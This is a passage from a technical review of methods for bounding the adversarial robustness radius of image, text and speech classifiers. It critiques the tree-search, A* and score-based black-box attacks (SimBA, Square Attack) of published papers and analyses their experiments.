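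3. **Playout.** From each new child, both players make random moves until the image gets the target label or its distance from the original exceeds a limit d.
4. **Backpropagation.** The algorithm passes the final distance back up the tree. Every node on the path adds it to a running total r and increases its visit count n by one.

In the 2020 version, each node also stores the closest final image found below it. In the cooperative game, a parent copies the closest image among its children, so the root always holds the closest one found so far. The averages r/n guide the search, and the image at the root is the result. Its distance never increases as the search continues.

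Both papers propose stopping when the best result has not improved for 1/ε rounds, where ε is a small number the tester chooses. With ε = 0.1, the search stops after 10 rounds without progress, and with ε = 0.05, after 20. A search stuck in a poor region meets this condition just as easily as one that has found the nearest adversarial example, so the rule gives no estimate of the remaining error.

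A playout that leaves the search region returns a distance slightly above d, even though the label never changed to the target. Wu and colleagues prove that the result of MCTS is never below the value of the game, which they define as just over d when the grid contains no adversarial example. If every playout fails, however, the search has found no adversarial example and the returned distance is not an upper bound on the radius, so the tester has to check the label.

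The 2018 version also commits to moves during the search. After a while, the child with the best average becomes the new root, and the search drops the other children. This concentrates the remaining effort, but a bad commitment can be permanent. Once a move has turned a mid-grey pixel white, no later move can restore it, and it counts towards the L0 distance of everything found afterwards. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012), a study of tree search in games, finds more generally that averaging can make poor early choices very hard to recover from. The 2020 version instead starts every round from the original image.

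### The selection weight

In the 2018 version, the reward for a playout is one divided by the final distance, so closer adversarial examples get higher rewards. A child's weight is its mean reward plus a bonus of √(2 ln N / n), where N is the number of visits to the parent and n is the number to the child. The bonus shrinks when the search visits the child and grows slowly when it visits the parent's other children instead.

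Wu and colleagues keep the bonus but replace the mean reward:

weight = d · n / r + √(2 ln N / n)

Since r/n is the child's mean distance, the first term is the limit d divided by that mean. The algorithm then draws a child at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Suppose that d = 10 and the parent has had 6 visits:

| Child | Visits n | Summed distance r | d · n / r | Bonus | Weight | Probability |
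|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 20 | 2.00 | 0.95 | 2.95 | 0.53 |
| B | 2 | 16 | 1.25 | 1.34 | 2.59 | 0.47 |

A has the better record, with a mean distance of 5 against 8, but B's larger bonus nearly makes up for it.

The 2018 weight would be higher for B. If every playout ended at its child's mean distance, the mean rewards would be 0.2 for A and 0.125 for B, and the weights would be 1.15 and 1.46. The bonus is much larger than the reward here, and how much larger depends on the units. Measuring pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides an L2 reward by 255 but leaves the bonus unchanged. Multiplying the reward by d, which is in the same units as the distance, removes this dependence.

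However, the newer formula averages the distances before inverting them, which can hide a good result. For example, a child whose two playouts ended at distances 2 and 8 has the same mean distance as one whose playouts both ended at 5, so the first term is 2 for each. The 2018 reward gives the first child 0.31 and the second 0.2, which is a more useful ranking for finding the nearest adversarial example.

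*Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem with averages. The moves replace words in a text, and the reward is the drop in the model's confidence. Averaging the reward over many simulations could hide an effective substitution, so the search uses the largest drop instead.

### What a round costs in queries

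The first player's choice of a feature doesn't alter the image, so it requires no query. Each pixel change produces a new image, which the tester must query to see whether the label has changed. A playout with 100 pixel changes therefore takes up to 100 queries. If each change shifts a different pixel by t, reaching an L2 distance of d takes about (d/t)² changes, which is 100 for d = 1 and t = 0.1.

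Most of the queries come from running a playout from every new child. If the 784 pixels form ten equal features, each has about 78 pixels and offers 156 moves. Expanding one such node at 100 queries per playout takes up to 15,600 queries, more than 15 times what the 2018 competition allowed for a whole image. An appendix by Wicker and colleagues describes a variant that uses fewer queries by adding one child per round and running one playout from it.

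A tester could also query only the last image of each playout. If its label has changed, bisecting a path of 100 moves takes at most seven more queries to find a boundary crossing, though not necessarily the first. This method uses fewer queries but can miss paths that cross the boundary and return.

Wu and colleagues' MCTS needs only labels, because the tester can compute the distances without the model. But with labels alone, every failed playout returns nearly the same distance, just over d, so the search has little to guide it until some playouts succeed. La Malfa and colleagues use score access, so they get a signal from every query. Their algorithm samples 1,000 substitutions for each word when it expands a node, so the first expansion for a 50-word text takes 50,000 queries.

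### Whether the search converges

Both papers on images state that MCTS is guaranteed to converge once the game tree is fully expanded, but acknowledge that this may take a very long time. Their estimate for small images is 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, nodes. A computer adding a billion nodes per second would need more than 10³³ times the age of the universe. Many of these nodes are duplicates, since changing the same pixels in a different order gives the same image, but there are still about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 pixels out of 1,000.

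The tree as defined is infinite, because a player may raise a pixel and then lower it again, restoring the earlier image, and the rules allow this to go on forever. Wu and colleagues argue that every play must end, but they overlook such reversals. Expanding the tree fully therefore requires banning repeated images or capping the number of moves. The settings for the 2018 tool include a simulation cut-off, presumably in moves, of 75 for MNIST (a standard set of handwritten digits) and 100 for CIFAR-10.

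Standard convergence results apply to a different selection rule. *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) describes the usual algorithm, UCT (Upper Confidence bounds for Trees), which always selects the child with the highest mean reward plus bonus. Over time, nearly all visits go to the best child, so the parent's average approaches that child's average, and the same happens at each level up to the root.

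In the worked example, if A's mean distance stayed at 5, taking the maximum would select A for the next four visits and then B. In the long run, B's share of the visits would fall towards zero. Wu and colleagues instead draw children by weight. As the bonuses fade, the weights settle at 2 and 1.25, so B keeps receiving 38% of the visits and the parent's mean distance settles at 6.15 instead of 5. A rival parent whose children both average 6 would then look better, although its best child is worse than A.

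The problem grows with the number of children. Suppose a node has 1,000 children and the best one has half the mean distance of the others. Once the bonuses have faded, the best child receives 0.2% of the visits. If this holds at 20 levels in a row, a single descent from the root has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁴ of choosing the best child at every level.

The standard results therefore don't apply, but a weaker one does. Every child always has some chance of being selected, so the search will eventually sample every path to the nearest adversarial grid point, and the root will then hold that image. But purely random playouts from the root would eventually find it too, so the guarantee gives no reason to prefer tree search to random search, and any evidence of an advantage has to come from experiments.

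Switching to the maximum would not by itself be enough to prove convergence. UCT's inventors, Kocsis and Szepesvári, published a convergence proof in 2006, but *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) reports a later objection that it relied on independence assumptions that don't hold in practice. The logarithmic bonus comes from problems in which each option has a fixed average reward, but the rewards from a child change as the search below it improves. In *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) prove the claimed result by replacing the logarithmic bonus with a polynomial one. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2024) also uses a polynomial bonus, a power of the parent's visits divided by a power of the child's, and states that logarithmic bonuses are not enough to prove convergence.

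La Malfa and colleagues do take the maximum and cite the 2006 guarantee. But they keep the logarithmic bonus and record the largest confidence drop instead of the average, so the guarantee doesn't cover their algorithm either.

The cooperative game does have an advantage in search time. Because both players have the same goal, it is effectively a one-player game. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* analyses a simplified version of UCT and finds that search time in one-player games depends on the number of critical choices, not their depth in the tree. With two opposed players, search time grows exponentially with the depth of those choices.

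### Lower bounds with A*

A* finds shortest paths through a graph. For each leaf of the partial search tree, it adds the distance covered so far to an estimate of the remaining distance, called the heuristic, then expands the leaf with the lowest total. If the heuristic is admissible, meaning it never overestimates the remaining distance, the first goal that A* selects for expansion is the nearest one. Until then, the lowest total among the leaves is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest goal.

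Wu and colleagues use the distance from the original image as the cost so far. Their heuristic is g(u)/K, the margin of the current image u divided by the Lipschitz bound. This safe distance never exceeds the distance from u to the nearest adversarial example. Like the lower bounds in the previous section, the heuristic requires score access and a valid K.

In the linear example the score is 3a + 4b − 10, K is 5, and the starting point (4, 2) has a total of 0 + 10/5 = 2. With a step of 0.1, its four neighbours have these totals:

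| Move | Distance so far | Heuristic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower b | 0.1 | 9.6 / 5 = 1.92 | 2.02 |
| Lower a | 0.1 | 9.7 / 5 = 1.94 | 2.04 |
| Raise a | 0.1 | 10.3 / 5 = 2.06 | 2.16 |
| Raise b | 0.1 | 10.4 / 5 = 2.08 | 2.18 |

A* therefore expands the point with the lower b first.

The total for lowering a is already too high. That step reaches (3.9, 2), which lies on a route to the nearest adversarial grid point, (2.9, 0.3), and that grid point is only 2.025 from the start. A* requires the cost so far and the remaining cost to add up to the total cost, but L2 distances don't add this way. The heuristic is admissible on its own, but adding the distance so far to it doesn't give a lower bound on the total distance.

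The error can be large for images. Suppose that moving all 784 pixels by one step flips the label, at an L2 distance of 28 steps, and that each move reduces the margin equally. After 196 moves, the distance is 14 steps and the heuristic is 21, so their sum is 35, a quarter more than the correct 28. If the label also flips when a single pixel moves 30 steps, which the same K allows, A* can select that adversarial example first and report 30 as the minimum distance.

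In L1, the distances add up as long as no move reverses an earlier one, so the method is sound there with an L1 constant. Barring reversals and using √(distance² + heuristic²) as the total fixes the method in L2. This total is 1.94 for the point (3.9, 2).

*Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) avoids the problem by using the cost of the route itself. It also shows that any lower bound on the minimal adversarial cost can serve as the heuristic, so a tester can speed up the search with a better bound. For continuous inputs, *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) notes that a coarser grid makes the search easier but can cause it to miss lower-cost adversarial examples.

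La Malfa and colleagues compute their lower bound by passing a region of possible inputs through the network layer by layer, with linear bounds on each layer's output, rather than by tree search. This gives a guarantee without a Lipschitz constant, but it requires the network's weights.

### Distance and depth in the tree

Wu and colleagues raise their lower bound one level of the tree at a time. When A* has explored every node down to a given depth without finding an adversarial example, they take the distance of the nodes at that depth as the new bound. They justify this by stating that all nodes on the same level are equally far from the original image. Two moves are enough to show that this is not true:

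| Two moves of size t | L1 distance | L2 distance | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different pixels | 2t | 1.41t | t |
| Same pixel, same direction | 2t | 2t | 2t |
| Same pixel, up then down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The claim holds in L1 if the search does not allow reversals and no pixel reaches the end of its range. It fails in L2 and L-infinity even under these conditions.

A weaker bound holds in L2. After a complete search to depth D, any remaining grid image needs at least D + 1 moves, so it is at least √(D + 1) · t away. For a depth of 99 this is 10t, whereas a tester who assumed that each level added t would claim 99t.

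Even 10t applies only to grid points. To bound the true radius, the tester must subtract the grid error, which is 14t for a 784-pixel image. The resulting bound is positive only at depths of 196 or more. With 1,568 moves available at each node, a complete tree of depth 196 has about 10⁶²⁶ nodes. By contrast, the bound g(x)/K is positive after one query.

### A* as an attack

Wu and colleagues also use A* to find adversarial examples, by multiplying the heuristic by a constant greater than 1. The heuristic can then overestimate the remaining distance, which makes it inadmissible. The search now ranks images with a small margin well ahead of images that are merely close to the original, so it moves toward the decision boundary instead of checking all the alternatives near the start.

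In the linear example, multiplying the heuristic by 10 makes the search lower b at every step, because that reduces the score fastest. After 26 moves and about 100 queries, the search reaches (4, −0.6), where the score is −0.4. The distance is 2.6, which is a valid upper bound but 30% above the true radius of 2. An admissible search would compare many more combinations of a and b before returning an answer.

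An attack doesn't need a valid Lipschitz constant. The enlarged heuristic is the margin multiplied by a number that the tester can choose freely, because one query is enough to check the resulting adversarial example. Inadmissible A* is therefore a black-box method for testers with score access.

The result can still support a lower bound if the original heuristic is valid and distances add up along the route, as in L1. By a standard result for A*, enlarging the heuristic by a factor w gives a distance at most w times the minimum. Dividing that distance by w gives a lower bound for the grid, although with a large w it may be weaker than the bound from the first query.

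### Alpha-beta pruning in the opposed game

In the competitive game, which measures feature robustness, the first player tries to maximize the distance and the second tries to minimize it. Alpha-beta pruning solves such games by tracking the best result each player can already guarantee and skipping moves that cannot change the outcome.

In the four-feature picture from the previous section, the attacker needs three pixels in the sky, four in the trees, three in the cat or five in the grass. Suppose the algorithm has fully searched the trees and found that the attacker needs four pixels there. When it then finds a three-pixel attack in the sky, it can skip the rest of the sky, because the first player would rather choose the trees. It can do the same with the cat. In the grass, it has to rule out every attack with four pixels or fewer before it can conclude that the attacker needs five. The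 order matters because, if the algorithm searched the grass first, it could drop each of the other features after finding a single attack there with five pixels or fewer.

After searching only the trees, the algorithm has a lower bound of four, since the first player can always choose that feature. An upper bound requires an adversarial example in every feature. If MCTS has found attacks with three pixels in the sky, six in the trees, four in the cat and five in the grass, feature robustness is at most six.

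Pruning doesn't reduce the work of proving that a feature withstands a given number of changes. For a feature with 78 pixels, checking every way to move up to three pixels one step up or down takes about 620,000 queries. The result would apply only to those step sizes and to an attacker confined to that feature. Feature robustness is never smaller than the radius, so a lower bound on feature robustness is not a lower bound on the radius.

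## Experiments with tree search on images, text and speech

Researchers have tested tree search on image classifiers, text classifiers and a speech recogniser. They found many adversarial examples close to the original input, which give valid upper bounds on the radius. But the smallest average distance on MNIST came from a tool that used A* and a saliency map instead of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The main comparisons on images also leave out random search. For one handwritten digit, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of more than 200.

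### Pixel counts on small images

Wicker and colleagues tested their tool, SafeCV, on 1,000 random images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. SafeCV combines SIFT keypoints with Monte Carlo tree search and needs only the model's output labels. With about a minute per image, it found adversarial examples at a mean L0 distance of 14.1 on MNIST and 9 on CIFAR-10.

They compared these distances with those of two white-box attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses gradients to minimise the size of the change, averaged 8.5 and 5.8. JSMA (Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack), which uses gradients to pick out influential pixels, averaged between 17 and 25, depending on the dataset and the version. SafeCV, which had no access to the weights, therefore found smaller changes on average than JSMA but larger ones than Carlini-Wagner.

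This ranking is uncertain because Wicker and colleagues copied the white-box figures from an earlier paper instead of running the attacks themselves. Their MNIST network had two convolutional layers, but their appendix lists four for the earlier paper's network, so it appears the attacks were run on different models.

The units also differ on CIFAR-10. According to a footnote, the Carlini-Wagner figure of 5.8 counts pixels, while the others count dimensions, so it could mean anything from 5.8 to 17.4 dimensions. SafeCV changes all three colour values of a pixel in one move, so its nine dimensions would be about three pixels, which would put it ahead of Carlini-Wagner. Wicker and colleagues nevertheless conclude that SafeCV did not beat that attack. MNIST doesn't have this problem because its images are greyscale, with one value per pixel.

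Wu and colleagues later ran six tools on the same two networks, using the first 1,000 test images of each dataset and measuring every distance as the number of pixels changed (L0). Their own tool, DeepGame, had the lowest mean distance on MNIST. The table lists their mean distances alongside the earlier ones.

| Tool | MNIST, 2018 | MNIST, 2020 | CIFAR-10, 2018 | CIFAR-10, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
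| DeepGame | – | 6.11 | – | 2.86 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 8.5 | 7.07 | 5.8 | 3.52 |
| L0-TRE | – | 10.85 | – | 2.62 |
| DLV | – | 13.02 | – | 3.52 |
| SafeCV | 14.1 | 27.96 | 9 | 9.19 |
| JSMA | 17–20 | 33.86 | 20–25 | 19.61 |

In this comparison, DeepGame ran inadmissible A*, which needs the model's scores, and divided the image into features with a saliency map of the network under test. Its figures are therefore not evidence for MCTS or for label-only search. The label-only tree search in the table is SafeCV, whose average on MNIST is more than four times DeepGame's.

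A tester with score access could reproduce DeepGame's approach, but it would need many queries. Each time A* expands an image, it tries every pixel in both directions, which takes up to 1,568 queries on MNIST. Changing six pixels one after another would take up to about 9,400 queries, more than nine times the 2018 competition's limit.

Tree search wasn't the best option on CIFAR-10 either. L0-TRE, a tensor-based tool that Wu and colleagues also class as black-box, found slightly closer adversarial examples than DeepGame. It took a quarter of a second per image, while DeepGame took about five seconds.

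SafeCV's average on MNIST doubled from 14.1 to 27.96 between the two papers. Several things changed at once:

- The later network had four convolutional layers instead of two.
- The test used the first 1,000 images instead of a random selection.
- SafeCV stopped after 12 seconds on average, although it had up to ten minutes, whereas the earlier runs had about a minute.

Stopping early may explain much of the difference. DLV, an older tool that Wu and colleagues also ran with a SIFT-based tree search, averaged 13.02 pixels but took about three minutes per image. A change of network alone explains the difference less convincingly, because Carlini-Wagner's average fell while SafeCV's rose. Whatever the cause, an average upper bound depends heavily on the set-up, so an auditor who compared SafeCV's 14.1 from one paper with a rival's 20 from another could easily rank the tools wrongly.

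Even the 2020 comparison has gaps. Wu and colleagues limited Carlini-Wagner to 100 optimisation steps, and a longer run might have found closer examples. They also averaged only over the adversarial examples each tool produced, without reporting how often each tool failed. A tool that fails on difficult images can therefore have a lower average than one that succeeds on them.

### One-pixel changes in a traffic-light classifier

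Wicker and colleagues also tested a network that had won the Nexar challenge, a public competition to classify dashboard-camera images by whether they show a red light, a green light or none. Its accuracy was above 90%. On 1,000 images, SafeCV changed the label by altering an average of 4.85 of the 37,632 dimensions, or fewer than two pixels if all three colour values of each pixel changed. It took 0.3 seconds per image.

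In a second test, Wicker and colleagues tried to make the network return "green" for the 500 images it didn't already classify as green. The search succeeded on all of them, with an average L0 distance of 3.23. In one case, changing a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 90% confidence. They call the scenario somewhat artificial, because a car's controller would also use other sensors.

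The targeted average is lower than the untargeted one, although an image's untargeted radius cannot be larger than its targeted radius. Either the images already classified as green were harder to change, or the untargeted search missed closer adversarial examples.

When changing one pixel is enough to change the model's prediction, the search has found the exact L0 radius, counted in pixels. An adversarial image must differ from the original in at least one pixel, so the upper bound of one is also a lower bound. This is a rare case in which queries alone determine the radius, without weights or a Lipschitz constant, but it only happens when the model is as fragile as possible.

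In a separate test, Wicker and colleagues photographed traffic lights in Oxford and altered the pictures until YOLO, an object-detection network, misclassified them. They then printed one altered picture and photographed it from several angles and distances. YOLO still classified the lights as objects such as ovens and microwaves. This is evidence that the error persists after printing and photographing, but it doesn't give a distance from the original image, since the process alters every pixel.

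### Convergence on single images

To show that MCTS converges, Wicker and colleagues plotted the best distance so far, the distance found in each round and the average over the last ten rounds. They treat the average approaching the best distance as evidence of convergence. But when a round fails to find an adversarial example, they record the best distance so far as that round's result. Ten failed rounds in a row would therefore make the average equal the best distance, and the search would appear to have converged.

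Two of the MNIST examples are more convincing. The search changed the label of each by altering two pixels in fewer than 50 rounds, and Wicker and colleagues report confirming that these results were optimal. An exhaustive search could feasibly check this claim because SafeCV sets pixels only to their highest or lowest value, so ruling out every one-pixel change takes at most 1,568 queries.

If the system accepts 256 levels per pixel, trying all 255 other values for each pixel takes 199,920 queries. If none of them changes the label, this proves from label queries alone that the L0 radius is at least two pixels. Raising the lower bound to three pixels would also require trying every two-pixel change, which takes about 20 billion queries.

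Wu and colleagues ran MCTS and admissible A* together on an MNIST image of a 4, with features from a saliency map, and measured distance in L2. After a few iterations, MCTS gave an upper bound of 2.84 and A* a lower bound of 0.012. Turning eight pixels from black to white gives an L2 distance of about 2.83, while changing one pixel by three of its 255 steps gives about 0.012. Both bounds improved during the search but were still a factor of 237 apart.

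The radius of 0.012 comes from a complete search to a given depth, so it applies only to the grid, although Wu and colleagues describe it as a radius of "absolute safety". Subtracting the grid error, which is 14 steps for this image, gives a bound on the true radius.

They don't give the step for this run, but the bound could not have been positive. It stays above zero only if the step is smaller than 0.012/14, or about 0.00086, which is less than a quarter of one grey level. With steps that small, even 14 moves of the same pixel in the same direction would change it by less than 0.012, so the search would have to go deeper than 14 moves. More than 10²⁹ different images lie 14 moves from the original. A* could not have checked them all, because its iterations took minutes at first and hours once the tree had grown.

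The figure may be a weak bound even on the grid. If the grid step was 0.012 or more, the bound holds without any search, because every other grid point is at least one step from the original.

The gap between the upper and lower bounds also widened as the search covered more of the image. Wu and colleagues divided the same digit into ten features and let the search change two of them, then gradually more, up to all ten. They ran 10 iterations of MCTS and 1,000 of A* each time.

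The experiments on feature robustness, where an opponent chooses which part of the image the attacker may change, include a similar problem. For a CIFAR-10 image of a ship, MCTS lowered the upper bound from 2.38 to 1.94 and then 1.75 in three iterations. Yet changing a single dimension in any of the three most influential features could alter the label. One dimension can change by at most 1, so the ordinary L2 radius was no more than 1.

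For a speed-limit sign, MCTS found no adversarial example in at least one feature. Wu and colleagues count this as a win for the player defending the image and conclude that a robust feature exists. A failed search doesn't prove this. For proof, an auditor would need a completed search of that feature and a bound for the inputs between grid points.

### Word substitutions

La Malfa and colleagues applied tree search to networks that classify film reviews and news. The networks represent each word as a vector, called an embedding, and the distance between two words is the distance between their vectors. For the upper bound, they replaced words with nearby ones until the label changed. For the lower bound, they used CNN-Cert and POPQORN, two tools that compute guarantees from a network's weights.

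They report averages over 100 texts per dataset for changes to a single word. The table shows the results for one 50-dimensional embedding, GloVe, with distances as a fraction of the largest possible distance between two words. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Dataset | Mean lower bound | Words with a successful replacement | Mean upper bound | Implied distance where a replacement succeeded |
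|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.018 | 5.1% | 0.951 | about 0.04 |
| AG News | 0.005 | 10.8% | 0.898 | about 0.06 |
| SST (film reviews) | 0.007 | 37.4% | 0.646 | about 0.05 |
| NEWS | 0.001 | 34.0% | 0.679 | about 0.06 |

The mean upper bounds are misleading because La Malfa and colleagues entered the largest possible distance, 1, for every word without a successful replacement. On SST, these words make up 62.6% of the total, so they contribute 0.626 to the mean of 0.646. The other 37.4% contribute the remaining 0.02, which implies an average distance of about 0.05 for them. Their upper bound is therefore roughly seven or eight times the mean lower bound, a much smaller gap than the overall averages suggest.

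Recording 1 for a failed search doesn't give a valid upper bound, because there may be no replacement that changes the label. In some IMDB reviews, the lower bound for a word was greater than the largest possible distance, which proves that no replacement for that word could change the label. These proofs used the networks' weights and were found only for some networks with low-dimensional embeddings. On SST, the mean lower bound fell from 0.278 with a 5-dimensional embedding to 0.002 with a 100-dimensional one.

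Even a perfect search would leave part of the remaining gap, because the lower bounds cover every vector in the embedding space, including those that don't correspond to any word. The search can use only real words and filters out many that don't fit the grammar. A network could therefore be safe against all replacements with real words at a distance where some other vector changes its label.

We also learn little about tree search from these single-word results, because a tree with one replacement per path has only one level, and the algorithm just samples replacements for each word in turn. The tree matters only when the search combines several replacements. In one such case, La Malfa and colleagues replaced "horrible" with "gratifying" and "horribly" with "decently" in a negative review, and the network's output changed to positive. The distance to the edited review is still an upper bound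 on the radius, but it isn't evidence of an error, since a reader would probably also call the edited review positive.

An exhaustive search over single-word replacements is possible. The longest SST texts in the study have 25 words, and the GloVe vocabulary has about 400,000, so trying every replacement in one of these texts takes about 10 million label queries. If none changes the label, the text is safe against any single-word replacement from that vocabulary. Trying every pair of replacements would take about 5 × 10¹³ queries.

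### Tree search against random choice

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) directly compared tree search with random selection in *Query-Efficient Adversarial Attack With Low Perturbation Against End-to-End Speech Recognition Systems*. Their attack alters a recording so that DeepSpeech, a neural speech recogniser, transcribes it as a chosen phrase, such as "open the door". It requires access to the model's scores.

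A two-second clip at 16,000 samples per second consists of 32,000 numbers, so estimating the gradient by changing each one separately would take at least 32,000 queries per step of the attack. Wang and colleagues found that most of these queries would be wasted, because only 5% of the numbers had a gradient of at least 80% of the maximum.

The attack uses a tree to find these influential numbers. The root contains the whole clip, which the attack splits at random into groups (eight in the best-performing version). It changes random subsets of each group and measures how much closer the output gets to the target phrase. It keeps splitting the most promising group, giving a bonus to groups it has rarely visited, until the groups are small. It then alters the numbers in the best groups and repeats the process on the new recording. Each step down this tree narrows down where to make a change,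 rather than adding another change as in the image trees.

On 200 clips from two datasets, the attack succeeded 98% and 99% of the time with a limit of 300,000 queries per clip. It needed 27% fewer queries than the best earlier methods. That reduction reflects several improvements together. When Wang and colleagues added only the tree to their baseline, the number of queries fell by 22%.

In another test, they gave each version 50,000 queries per clip. Random selection succeeded on 71% of clips and tree search on 79%, a difference of 16 clips if the test used all 200. The standard error of that difference is about 4 percentage points if the two results are treated as independent, and 79% was the best result among several tree settings, so the true advantage could be smaller. Tree search was also slower at the start of an attack and caught up only later, when few useful numbers remained, so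 a tester with a small query budget might do better with random selection.

Wang and colleagues report success rates and noise levels, but not the smallest distance found for each clip. Their signal-to-noise ratio was 31% higher than those of earlier methods, which were all below 18 decibels. If the best of those ratios was close to 18, the improvement is about 5.6 decibels, which reduces the L2 size of the perturbation by nearly half. This suggests that the tree-based attack gives tighter upper bounds on the targeted radius, although the tree may not account for all of the improvement.

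The evidence that the tree helps is weaker for images. Both Wicker and colleagues and Wu and colleagues mention an earlier attack that searched randomly around an image and was efficient in some instances, but neither comparison table includes it. The tree may have contributed little to some of the image results. On the traffic-light images, SafeCV found one-pixel changes within eight simulations, which is too few for the visit counts and averages to guide the search much. For VGG16, a network trained on ImageNet, Wicker and colleagues show two adversarial examples, with 113 and 143 changed pixels, after 20 simulations. Most of those changes probably came from random playouts weighted by SIFT.

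Both image papers also limit the search by time instead of by queries. A fast graphics card can process hundreds of images at once, so an attack that takes four seconds in a laboratory may need thousands of queries. Someone testing a remote service pays for each query and may have to wait for each answer. The times Wu and colleagues report are useful for comparing software on the same machine, but they don't show which method would find the closest example with a fixed number of queries.

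The models are also old. The CIFAR-10 network in the 2020 comparison classified only 78.3% of test images correctly, and La Malfa and colleagues left networks with attention, which current language models use, to future work. A more informative experiment on images would use a current classifier and give MCTS and random search the same pixel probabilities and number of queries. Any difference in the distances they found would then be due to the tree.

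## Experiments with access to scores

A tester with score access can see whether a change has moved the input closer to the decision boundary, even when the label stays the same. Attacks use this information mainly to estimate the gradient from score differences, or to try random changes and keep only those that reduce the margin, which is the original class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) notes that strong score-based attacks can succeed with dozens of queries, while label-only attacks need thousands.

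Most of these are fixed-size attacks, so a tester has to run them at several sizes to estimate a radius. On models trained to resist attacks, a leading score-based attack fails on well over half of the images known to have adversarial examples, so its failures don't support a lower bound on the radius.

### Estimating the gradient

The simplest method, finite differences, changes one entry of the input at a time by a small amount and divides the change in the margin by that amount. For an input with d entries this takes d + 1 queries, or 2d if the tester queries on both sides of the input to reduce the error. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 entries, so 10,000 queries are enough for three gradient estimates at most. For a 299-by-299 image, one estimate takes more than 268,000 queries.

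Natural evolution strategies (NES) change all the entries at once, in random directions, and average the results. If L is the margin, σ a small distance and u₁, …, uₘ are lists of random numbers from the standard normal distribution, the estimate is

ĝ = (1 / 2mσ) · Σ [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

Each estimate takes 2m queries, and the tester chooses m. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes an estimator of this type as widely used.

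In the linear example, where the score is 3a + 4b − 10, the direction (1, 1) gives a slope of 7 and contributes (7, 7) to the sum. The direction (1, −1) gives a slope of −1 and contributes (−1, 1). Their average is (3, 4), the exact gradient. Two random directions would rarely give the exact gradient, but the estimate for a linear score is correct on average, and the errors cancel as m grows.

They cancel slowly when the input has many entries. The cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(m / (m + d)), so 50 pairs of queries on a 32-by-32 colour image give a cosine of about 0.13. An attack limited in L-infinity usually moves each entry up or down according to the sign of the estimate. If all the true slopes were equally steep, 50 pairs would give the right sign for about 55% of the entries.

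Random directions let the attack take a step after 100 queries and then measure the slope again at the new point, instead of using thousands of queries to measure a slope that may soon change. The errors of successive steps also partly cancel. Each query still gives no more information than it would with finite differences.

A tester can save queries by searching fewer dimensions. Earlier attacks restricted the changes to the main patterns of variation in the data, or changed blocks of pixels together. The Bandits attack reuses the gradient from the previous step and relies on neighbouring pixels having similar gradients. These methods can miss closer adversarial examples that don't fit the assumed pattern.

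All these methods depend on the local slope being informative. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) note that defences that hide the gradient affect finite differences as well as white-box attacks.

### Random search

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced SimBA, which starts with a set of perpendicular directions of length 1. SimBA picks one at random and adds a small step in that direction to the image. If the probability of the original class falls, it keeps the change. If not, it tries subtracting the step. If neither helps, it leaves the image unchanged and picks another direction. Each direction takes at most two queries.

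The directions can be single pixel values or cosine waves across the image. The cosine version favours low frequencies, where random noise is more likely to change the label.

SimBA doesn't need a preset L2 distance, because the number and size of its steps limit how far the image can move. If it never repeats a direction, T steps of size ε move the image at most √T · ε in L2, a bound that *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) gives in squared form. With steps of size 0.2, an adversarial example found after 100 accepted steps shows that the radius is at most 2.

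Andriushchenko and colleagues criticise SimBA for making only small changes and for being unable to undo poor ones, since every later change is perpendicular to them. Their own method, Square Attack, uses the whole permitted distance from the start. In L-infinity, it sets nearly every pixel value to the original plus or minus the limit ε and then searches for a good combination of signs:

1. It starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, with random signs for each colour.
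2. It picks a square at a random position and, for each colour, gives the whole square one random sign.
3. It queries the new image and keeps the change only if the margin has fallen.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the label changes or the budget runs out.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule that halves their area eight times over 10,000 queries. If they start at 5% of a 224-by-224 image, their sides shrink from 50 pixels to 3. In L2, a larger change in one place leaves less for the rest of the image, so the attack moves part of the perturbation from one window to another.

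The linear example shows the rule for accepting changes. From (4, 2) with a limit of 1.5, the attack might start at (5.5, 3.5), where the score is 20.5. Switching the sign for a moves the point to (2.5, 3.5) and lowers the score to 11.5, so the attack keeps that change. Switching the sign for b then moves it to (2.5, 0.5) and lowers the score to −0.5, which changes the label. With a limit of 1.4, the attack fails because the L-infinity radius is 1.43, and even the best corner has a score of 0.2.

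Square changes are well suited to attacking convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters across it. A filter that adds up nine neighbouring pixels responds strongly if they all change in the same direction, but random changes mostly cancel out. For a fixed number of pixels, a square also completely covers more filter positions than a thinner shape. A 6-by-6 square contains 16 complete 3-by-3 windows, while a 3-by-12 strip contains 10. Earlier attacks also used squares but fixed them to a grid, whereas Square Attack can place them anywhere.

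On ImageNet, Square Attack needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier L-infinity attack. It also doesn't estimate local gradients, so misleading gradients affect it less.

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a variant of the search, if run long enough, reaches a point where the gradient of the margin is arbitrarily small. That point could be a local minimum where the original label still wins, even though an adversarial example exists elsewhere within the distance limit, so the proof doesn't make a failed search evidence of safety. The proof also assumes a smooth function and leaves out the distance limit, and one of its conditions doesn't directly hold for the square-shaped changes of the L-infinity attack.

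### Turning a fixed-size attack into a radius estimate

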